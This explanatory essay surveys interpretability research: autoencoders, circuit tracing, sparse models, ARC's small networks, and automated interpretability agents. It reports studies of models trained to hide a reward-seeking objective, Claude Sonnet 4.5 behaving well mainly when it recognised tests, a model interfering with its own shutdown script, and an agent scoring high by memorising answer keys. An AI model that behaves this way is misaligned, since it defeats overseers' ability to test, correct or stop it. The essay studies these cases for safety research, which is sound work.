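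In this study too, a limited insight came before the gain. A probe can detect that Gemma's activity differs between true and false claims without showing how Gemma reaches either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also gives reason to doubt that more interpretable features make better tools. It compared 90 sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into features, and found a rank correlation of about 0.3 between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered a model. At that correlation, the more interpretable of two autoencoders would be the better steering tool about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

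### The price of a readable model

Researchers could avoid much of this work if they trained models to be understandable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In an ordinary network, almost every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and one neuron often takes part in many unrelated computations. The team trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

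To measure the benefit, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance above a set level. What remained is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The quotation-mark circuit had only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

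The team also used the explanations to predict errors. To track how deeply lists were nested, a second circuit averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The team correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in both training and use, as ordinary models of the same capability. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a company that switched to sparse models would fall roughly three to four years behind, assuming the ratio held at that scale. For a fixed number of non-zero weights, wider networks were both more capable and easier to interpret. But the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that this method will ever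 produce a frontier model. They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the same circuits in ordinary models.

Follow-up work has strengthened the case for sparsity's benefits but has not removed its drawback. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights each have an understandable role, which is not true of ordinary models.

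Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs used a much less compute-intensive design for Steerling-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model whose loss they forecast. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore hidden tokens in a text instead of predicting one token after another. An extra module just before the output holds only 4% of the parameters. The module scores about 33,000 named concepts and three times as many that the model learns on its own, then adds up their effects on each word. A user can see how much a concept contributed to a word and strengthen or weaken that concept.

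On benchmarks, Steerling came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, and conclude that interpretability imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. The fits behind this conclusion are uncertain. The module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which handicaps them and makes improvement with scale look faster. Taken literally, the fits also imply that interpretable models have a lower minimum loss than ordinary ones, which is more likely an artefact than a real advantage.

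Steerling is readable in a narrower sense than a sparse transformer. Its module shows which concepts led to a word, but the layers that decide which concepts apply are as opaque as those in an ordinary model. Some information also bypasses the concepts through a channel the team kept because removing it reduced the model's capability too much. The two designs' trade-offs therefore aren't directly comparable, and so far nobody has made a model's whole computation readable with trade-offs a frontier company would accept.

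### Whether publishing helps capability more than safety

If understanding can improve models, safety researchers who publish their findings may speed up the technology they worry about. H3 is the clearest example, because its designers took their tests from published research on induction heads. A company can use a better architecture immediately, while the safety benefits of the same discovery may take years or never come. On this view, researchers should keep some results private, or share them only with people who work on safety.

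Christopher Potts of Stanford unintentionally strengthens this worry in his essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which defends the field against critics who think it has not improved AI. Besides H3, he credits careful analysis with better image classifiers and new ways of encoding word order that helped models handle long texts. He counts informal analysis as interpretability, so his list is longer than it would be under a stricter definition. But he finds no comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, apparently without studying its internals. Potts wants the field to produce more improvements in models and to "diversify away from AI safety", which is close to what the worried researchers fear.

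People who favour publishing can reply that the gains have been small compared with other sources of progress in capability. Even if Hyena's 20% saving had held up for frontier language models, it would have equalled only about seven weeks of growth in training compute at a rate of fivefold a year. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to check the leading companies' claims, because they depend on published methods, while the companies can study their own models in private. Gao and colleagues, for example, released their sparse models and circuits for others to examine.

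The risk depends on the kind of result. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Chinchilla correction produced a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency. That equals about ten months of compute growth at the same rate, and any developer could apply the correction to the next model. An explanation of why one existing model deceives its users would help a competitor much less. The case for caution is therefore strongest for general theory and findings that suggest a new architecture, and weakest for work that explains a particular model's faults.

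## How fast interpretability and theory are advancing

The risk from publishing also depends on how quickly researchers make discoveries worth keeping secret, and that pace looks very different depending on what counts as understanding a network. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of features that Anthropic extracted from a single language model rose from thousands to over 30 million. Yet the largest network that researchers at the Alignment Research Center believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

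### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. Researchers first tried to interpret it one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept across several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

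For example, two neurons could represent cats as (1, 0), cars as (−0.5, 0.87) and courtrooms as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes for all three, so it has no single meaning. But if only one concept is present, the two values together identify it.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such directions. An encoder E turns the activity x into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder D turns the list back into a copy x̂ of the activity:

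f = ReLU(Ex), x̂ = Df

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Leaving out some constants, training adjusts E and D to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example, an autoencoder that has learned the three directions compares (1, 0) with each of them and gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5. After ReLU only "cats" is left, and the decoder returns exactly (1, 0). If cats and cars appear together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder gives each concept a strength of 0.5, and the copy is half as large as it should be. Concepts that share neurons interfere with one another, so the method works best when few concepts are active at once.

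Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. People or another language model name each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. Amodei mentions one feature for literal or figurative hedging and another for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can also strengthen a feature to see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

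### From features to circuits

Features show which concepts are active but not how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out Anthropic's method for finding those connections. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process the information at each token. An autoencoder copies the activity it reads, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP layer and imitates what comes out, so its features can take the place of the layer's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can also contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. Their procedure has five steps:

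1. Train the transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers with few active features.
2. Run the original model on one prompt, copy its attention patterns, and add error terms that cover any difference between the imitation and the original.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the features and connections that matter least to the answer. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
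5. Suppress or add features in the original model to see whether it reacts as the remaining graph predicts.

An earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later feature. If a Dallas feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a Texas feature has a strength of 1.5, it contributes 3. These contributions add up when the attention patterns are fixed.

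Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. To check the two-step route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, they suppressed the Texas features and added California ones, and the model then answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a shortcut, so the model did not rely on the two-step route alone.

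In another case, the model had to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and changing them changed how the second line ended, so the model had evidently planned its rhyme. The team found such features in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some of the words.

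Because the method copies the attention patterns, the graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

### Counting features

Progress in interpretability is easiest to measure by size. In 2023 Anthropic researchers broke the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into over 4,000 features. A year later the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and its 2025 transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku also had 30 million. The models being studied have kept growing too. In February 2026 Goodfire described how to collect internal activity from a model with a trillion parameters.

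Researchers choose the number of features before they train an autoencoder or transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with between 300,000 and 30 million features on the same model, so the number of features reflects their budget at least as much as what they learned. If Amodei is right that even a small model may hold a billion concepts, 30 million would be 3% of them.

Some of the features may also not be real. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well with features that have little to do with the ones that produced it. Recovering the true features of a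 real model may be easier or harder, but nobody has a list of them to check against.

### How much an imitation loses

Researchers also test an autoencoder by replacing a model's activity with the autoencoder's copy and measuring how well the model still works. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, with such a copy inserted, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, cutting compute that much would raise the reducible loss by half. The autoencoder had therefore discarded activity that was useful to the model, and this might include what drives the subtle or rare behaviour that safety researchers want to find.

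In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model at once with a transcoder. For the largest version, the top next-token prediction matched the original model's half the time. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would be higher on ordinary text, which includes easier tokens. The test is too different from OpenAI's to show whether fidelity improved between 2024 and 2025.

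Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, avoided the problem by keeping the model's own neurons. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers to zero for each prediction. Loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. But some of the loss is irreducible, so the rise is larger as a share of the loss that training can remove. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula implies that a 2.9% rise in loss would undo roughly a sixfold increase in training compute. This conversion is rough, because Qwen is a different model and the researchers used different text, but it suggests that the small activations matter more than the percentage implies.

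Even a perfect copy of the outputs could misrepresent how the model produced them. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a one-week research project, compared the circuits that cross-layer transcoders found with known computations. Suppose a model computes B from A, and then C from B. A cross-layer feature that detects A can produce C directly, so the transcoder can get the right answer without B and use fewer features, which its training rewards. The resulting graph then omits a step that the model performs. The project's evidence that this problem affects real language models is preliminary.

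Anthropic's researchers guard against some of these errors in their final step, when they change features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answers, because part of the agreement between features follows automatically from how they ran the experiments.

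Researchers estimate that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, its graphs explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers are more candid than most who report such statistics, but their figure would be hard to track from year to year because it depends on what they find satisfying and which prompts they choose. Choosing easier prompts could raise it.

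### Searching for planted faults

The most relevant test for safety is whether looking inside a model helps people find something wrong with it. In an auditing game, one team deliberately gives a model a fault and others try to discover it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to do whatever it believed its training would reward, and to hide this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

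Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. The game does not show that they needed those tools, since teams also studied the model's behaviour and its training data, and an ordinary search of the data by meaning also worked well.

AuditBench, released in 2026, is a benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours that they don't disclose when asked. An AI investigator tries to identify each behaviour using different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that produced a wide variety of prompts and examined the replies. Its success varied greatly with the method used to plant the behaviour, so results on planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise by accident.

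The clearest practical success came from the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model ran, misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

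This evidence is important because behavioural tests alone had been falsely reassuring. But subtracting a direction can have side effects, so some of the 8% may have come from the intervention itself. The researchers also understood little of what the model was doing. They derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

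A few weeks earlier, Potts had written that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely mainly on large teams searching for weaknesses in its behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability for when behavioural tests began to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 audit suggests that some of these tests were already failing.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether this work was useful by trying to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. If the autoencoders' features matched the model's real concepts, a detector that used only a few features should ignore irrelevant details and work well on jailbreaks it had not seen.

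Researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks. Some examples were deliberately misleading. One kind quoted a harmful request but asked only for its word count, so a detector that reacted to alarming words would misclassify it.

The simplest detector, a linear probe, did best and was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. It multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results, without trying to identify concepts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features handled familiar kinds of request but did distinctly worse on new ones, and training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

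A linear probe applied to the autoencoder's copy of the model's activity also did worse than one applied to the original, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information. It was unsuited to detecting harmful intent, perhaps because it missed a concept that the model has, or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

The autoencoder did help in one respect, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training examples were formatted differently. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could catch such problems about as well.

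Later that year the team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda, the team's leader, explained the change in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Under the new approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They still think autoencoders are good for finding things nobody thought to look for, but that it is better to collect examples when they already know what they are looking for.

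A case Nanda described to Wiblin shows why simple methods are attractive. A model told to finish some mathematics problems had interfered with a script that would shut it down, which looked like a desire for self-preservation. Nanda's team read its chain of thought, without needing to look inside the network, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, it stopped resisting.

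The 2026 critique *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that pragmatic interpretability will displace research that aims at understanding. Methods that examine a model's internals take extra work, but researchers judge them against methods that don't, so only work that improves the chosen score continues. The post also questions natural language autoencoders, which put a model's internal activity into words, because the description may be invented and nobody can trace which part of the activity produced it.

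Google DeepMind's approach partly accounts for this objection, because the measurable task can be to test a prediction that follows from an explanation. But such tests reward understanding only if researchers choose predictions that a simpler method could not have made. Researchers in a young field could also abandon a good idea because its first versions perform worse than a mature alternative, as neural networks did for decades.

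Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability probably won't succeed, at least in the time available. He used to expect a small chance of an enormous benefit from interpretability, and now expects a large chance of a moderate one.

### Anthropic's aim for 2027

Amodei was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in 2025, where he wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagined something like a medical scan that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks, and gaps in ability. His forecast was slower than the goal. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching that stage within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

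Anthropic has a few weeks or about a year left to meet its goal, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. The evidence so far falls well short of the goal. To show that a method reliably finds most problems, researchers would need a set of models with known problems, a high detection rate, and few false alarms on models without problems. Auditing games and AuditBench provide such a set, but on AuditBench the best results came from questioning the models. The Sonnet 4.5 audit found one serious problem, but researchers already had reason to suspect it, which made it much easier to find than a problem they didn't suspect.

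### Whether neurons were readable all along

The strongest recent case for optimism is Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026. Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, argues that superposition was largely a misreading and that people can study most neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder to untangle them.

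The argument starts with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that supplied the best-known evidence of tangled neurons. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Newsroom America (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another famous case, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron recovers it.

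Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but added architectural changes that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100% of neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This matters for the trade-off between capability and readability because OpenAI's sparse transformers needed far more compute to become readable, whereas these changes were meant to make the network learn better anyway.

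Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from the open model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts each neuron as two poles, one for strongly positive values and one for strongly negative values. About 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

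The rise from 1.7% to 90% in three years is hard to interpret because the models, the tools and the standard for "one job" all changed. Cammarata says the figure depends on where one sets the threshold and should serve only as a rough guide. It also depends heavily on how one treats related meanings. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. These might look unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but someone who had watched it develop would see one concept that had expanded, a pattern Cammarata calls recursive generalization. That interpretation is reasonable, though researchers can find some connection between almost any two meanings if they look hard enough.

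Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict which passages activate them. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the comparison passages were random text, which isn't difficult to tell from a passage about, for example, Colorado. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, passages about Utah would have been a harder test.

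In a second, more demanding test, the team switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. These results show that the descriptions capture much of what neurons do when they are highly active, though the team accepts that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

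Reactions to the essay were sharply divided. Potts called it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%. Someone could know what each neuron detects without knowing how billions of connections combine to produce a particular decision, and ARC requires an explanation to account for that result.

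### What counts as a full explanation

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of very small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC published them as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand large models completely. ARC defines an explanation of a network as an estimate of its performance, derived from its structure rather than from running it on examples.

ARC judges such an estimate in two ways. The easier standard requires the estimate to be at least as accurate as testing the network on random examples with the same amount of computing. The harder one is surprise accounting, which adds up the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. Checking something that had an even chance of being false adds one bit to the total. ARC considers an explanation full if its total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the network.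 An explanation that relies on too many coincidences fails this test, even if all of them are true.

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest takes two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It reads them one at a time, stores what it needs in two neurons, and gives each position a score. ARC's analysis led to a perfect version with simple weights, which works as follows for numbers x₀ and x₁:

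1. After the first number, the neurons hold max(0, x₀) and max(0, −x₀).
2. After the second, they hold max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁).
3. The first position scores the first neuron minus the second, which is x₁ − x₀. The second position scores the opposite, x₀ − x₁.

With the numbers 3 and 5, the neurons go from 3 and 0 to 2 and 0. The first position scores 2 and the second −2, so the network correctly picks the 3.

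The trained network has ten parameters with the same pattern of signs but less tidy sizes. It ends with one or both neurons active, depending on the two numbers. When only one is active, the network's answer is always right. When both are active, the answer depends on two multipliers, one for each number, that should be equal. After training, they differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes a mistake only if the two numbers are almost identical. For random numbers from a bell curve, a geometric calculation gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this precisely by random testing would take tens of thousands of examples.

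The explanation takes about 40 bits. ARC had to check ten signs and the sizes of four weights (14 bits), which of two multipliers was larger in four cases (4 bits), and that two pairs of multipliers were nearly equal (11 bits per pair). Training plausibly needed about that much selection, so ARC counts the network as fully understood.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of the explanation | Accuracy of a network ARC built by hand |
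|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Full | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial | 99%, with more neurons |

The method used on the smallest network checks each combination of active neurons separately. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC had to use approximate symmetries to shorten the work for the 32-parameter network. For the 432-parameter network, it looked for features instead. One neuron holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one, and others hold the largest number with one item left out. These values help identify the second-largest number, because it becomes the maximum when the largest is left out.

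In this way, ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and small errors in the description of each neuron add up. As a result, although ARC can describe several of the network's parts and build a better network on similar principles, it can't calculate the trained network's accuracy as well as random testing can. ARC would consider a method that matched random testing a major research breakthrough.

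This is strong evidence that readable neurons aren't enough for a full explanation. It is weaker evidence that people can't make large models safe, because a safety team may need to answer only a few questions. A linear probe can detect harmful requests without explaining why the network is accurate. A full explanation would be most valuable for rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion requests, testers will probably never see it, but an estimate based on the network's structure might reveal it.

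ARC has increased its commitment to this work. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its returning executive director says ARC is making an ambitious bet that it can find mechanistic explanations and use them to detect misalignment. ARC wants algorithms to produce these explanations. It accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for the result, because a computer could use such an explanation to predict a model's behaviour even if no person could understand it.

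### A theory of how networks learn

ARC studies trained networks, while Simon and colleagues want to explain how training produces them. In April 2026 they argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is already forming, and proposed calling it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. Researchers know the exact rule that changes a network's weights and can record every weight at every step, so training is hard to explain because it is complex.

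Their first line of evidence is that mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. A linear network with two weights, u and v, gives the flavour. It multiplies its input by u and then by v, and has to learn to multiply by s in total. If both weights start out small and equal, and training moves in very small steps, the product w = uv changes at the rate

dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

Learning is slow while w is small, then speeds up, and levels off as w approaches s. Starting from 0.001, a product with a target of 4 reaches half its target in 1.04 units of time, while one with a target of 1 takes 3.45. So a network that learns both patterns at once will pick up the stronger one first, in a sudden step. The solved case suggests why larger networks can also learn in steps, but it doesn't prove that the cause is the same.

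Other theoretical evidence is closer to practice. Theorists can simplify a network by letting its width or depth grow without limit, as in the work behind the μP rules for tuning large models. They can find simple laws, such as scaling laws, for overall quantities, and can separate the effects of training settings from the rest of training. They have also found that different networks often learn similar internal representations, which suggests there are general facts to explain.

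All of this is good evidence that a theory is possible, but it is at an early stage. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws as one of ten open problems. Researchers have measured the exponents that determine the returns to training compute, but they can't yet derive them for real language models from the training rule and the data.

Proponents of learning mechanics expect their theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, so AlgZoo doesn't refute their case. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and a gas of five molecules would be a poor test of their theory. Learning mechanics likewise aims to predict broad averages over large networks. Developers might use it to predict how much a model will improve with more data, or to choose training settings.

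Simon and colleagues hope it will eventually give safety research a firmer basis too, partly by helping interpretability researchers decide what to look for. But they favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees about the worst case. A theory could accurately predict a model's average error without helping anyone find the one request in a million that makes the model do something dangerous.

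## The argument that understanding cannot keep pace

A better theory or a fuller account of a model's neurons improves safety only if researchers have it before developers build the models that make it necessary. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and on his own dates the models win. In 2025 he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, years before he expected a reliable scan for faults. The general argument that understanding will lose this race has four premises:

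1. Capability grows exponentially.
2. Each new model is harder to understand to a given standard.
3. The pace of understanding depends on human researchers, who are scarce.
4. Partial understanding is not enough for safety.

If all four are true, the gap between what models can do and what people know about them widens until it is dangerous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a similar problem at Anthropic in 2025, in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. He uses "capability frontier" for the most powerful system a developer has built, and "safety range" for the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. The developer has to keep the frontier below the safety range, either by raising the range or by holding back the frontier.

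### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a developer releases a new model every 6 months, and a team needs 4 months to audit the first one to a fixed standard. Each model takes 1.5 times as much work to audit as the one before, but better tools let the team work 1.2 times as fast with each new model. Each audit therefore takes 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times as long as the last. The final column shows the result if the team works 1.6 times as fast with each new model instead.

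| Model | Arrives (month) | Length of audit (months) | Audit ends (month) | Length of audit with 1.6-fold tools (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 12 | 6.25 | 18.25 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 7.8 | 26.1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 24 | 9.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 30 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 2.9 |

The team falls behind at the third model, because the developer releases the fourth before the third audit ends. By the time the team finishes the sixth audit, the developer is releasing the ninth model.

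Some remedies only delay the problem. Doubling the number of auditors halves the time each audit takes, but the sixth model's audit still takes more than 6 months. Reusing 40% of the work from the previous model also delays the problem until the sixth model. So does releasing a model every 12 months, provided the longer wait doesn't make each model a bigger advance over the last.

The outcome changes permanently only if tools improve at least as fast as difficulty grows. If the tools get 1.5 times faster with each model, every audit takes 4 months, and at 1.6 times audits get shorter. The tools can improve more slowly at first. If the speed-up is 1.2-fold after the first model, 1.3-fold after the second and so on, audits peak at about 6.2 months. The team is never more than two weeks late and has caught up by the seventh model.

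Nobody has measured either rate for real audits, so this is not a forecast, but it shows where each later premise matters. The second premise concerns the 1.5, the third concerns the 1.2, and the fourth concerns the standard an audit must meet.

### Whether the growth has to be exponential

The first premise is true on some measures and false on others. METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months, while the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in something closer to a straight line. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of AISI also points out that alignment research (making a model reliably pursue what its developers intend) and capabilities research have no common unit of progress. He says what matters is whether researchers have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time a model reaches that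 level.

The argument therefore depends on the difficulty of understanding models growing exponentially, whether or not capability does. Suppose that at the team's starting speed the audits would take 4, 6, 8 and then 10 months, and keep growing by two months per model. If tools still improve 1.2-fold per model, the actual audits would peak at just under 5.8 months and then get shorter, so the team would never fall behind. For the argument to hold, difficulty must keep growing by a larger percentage than tools improve. Exponential growth in capability doesn't guarantee this, because nobody knows how much harder a model becomes to understand when, for example, its time horizon doubles.

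### What carries over from one model to the next

There are good reasons to expect newer models to be harder to understand. Amodei says that larger models are more complicated, and people now use them for more complicated work. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent's failures, by contrast, build up over a long series of actions, and the computation behind them may be spread over many components and steps.

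The best objection is that researchers don't start again with each model. According to the universality hypothesis, the same features and circuits reappear in different networks. If that is right, a team that has found how one model copies a name from earlier in a text knows what to look for in the next one. Newer designs may even be easier to understand, as Cammarata found when he rebuilt an old image network with modern architectural changes.

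In one much-studied task, the general approach carried over from one model to another, but researchers had to find the components again. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, and it has to identify Mary as the recipient. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists published explanations of how two small models do this. The explanation for GPT-2 Small involves 18 attention heads in six groups, and the one for Pythia-160M involves 14 heads in seven groups. Some of the difference may come from the researchers rather than the models.

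Software and methods carry over to new models better than findings do. A team can reuse its sparse autoencoder code on a new model, but it has to train a new autoencoder and label its features again. Methods can also stop working. A report on FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists interpretations based on wrong assumptions about structure and probes that a model learns to evade.

In the toy model, reusing a constant share of earlier work only delays the point at which audits fall behind. The audits will keep getting longer unless the share of work that the team has to redo shrinks by a fifth with every model. A general theory of networks might achieve this, but a growing collection of findings about particular models probably would not.

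### AI agents that explain circuits

The third premise was close to the truth until recently. Nanda told Wiblin in 2025 that his field had grown to a couple of hundred people. AI agents can now do some of the work. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan calls interpretability "a dream problem for research agents". The experiments run entirely on computers, and an agent can test a causal claim by changing the network.

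Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small transformers whose workings the researchers already knew. For each part of a circuit, an agent proposed what the part did, then interfered with that part to test the proposal. If the test contradicted the proposal, the agent tried another explanation. The agent also had to choose one of five labels for each part's role and infer the whole circuit's task.

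The best model for labelling labelled 79% of the parts correctly, and the best model for inferring tasks got 83% of the tasks right. These scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose the most common label would have scored 44%, and the circuits had only about two parts on average. The agents' written descriptions, which are closer to what a safety researcher needs, scored at most 0.59 out of 1. In a more realistic case, a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten parts correctly. The stronger models usually began with sensible hypotheses, and most of their failures came later, from incomplete tests or code that didn't run.

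Haklay and colleagues compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with human explanations. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, came close to the human results but did not consistently match them. It also did no better than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results in a single request, so designing its own experiments brought no clear benefit.

The human explanations were a poor answer key. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 passages of ordinary text that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The model had also memorised at least one of the published explanations and could guess others from superficial clues, so it could score highly without doing the research.

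In both studies, the agents started with a circuit that someone had already located. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) finds features as well as explaining them, so agents are beginning to take over the search too. But *AuditBench* (2026) reports that some tools that performed well on their own did not help an AI agent find hidden behaviours.

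### Automated alignment researchers

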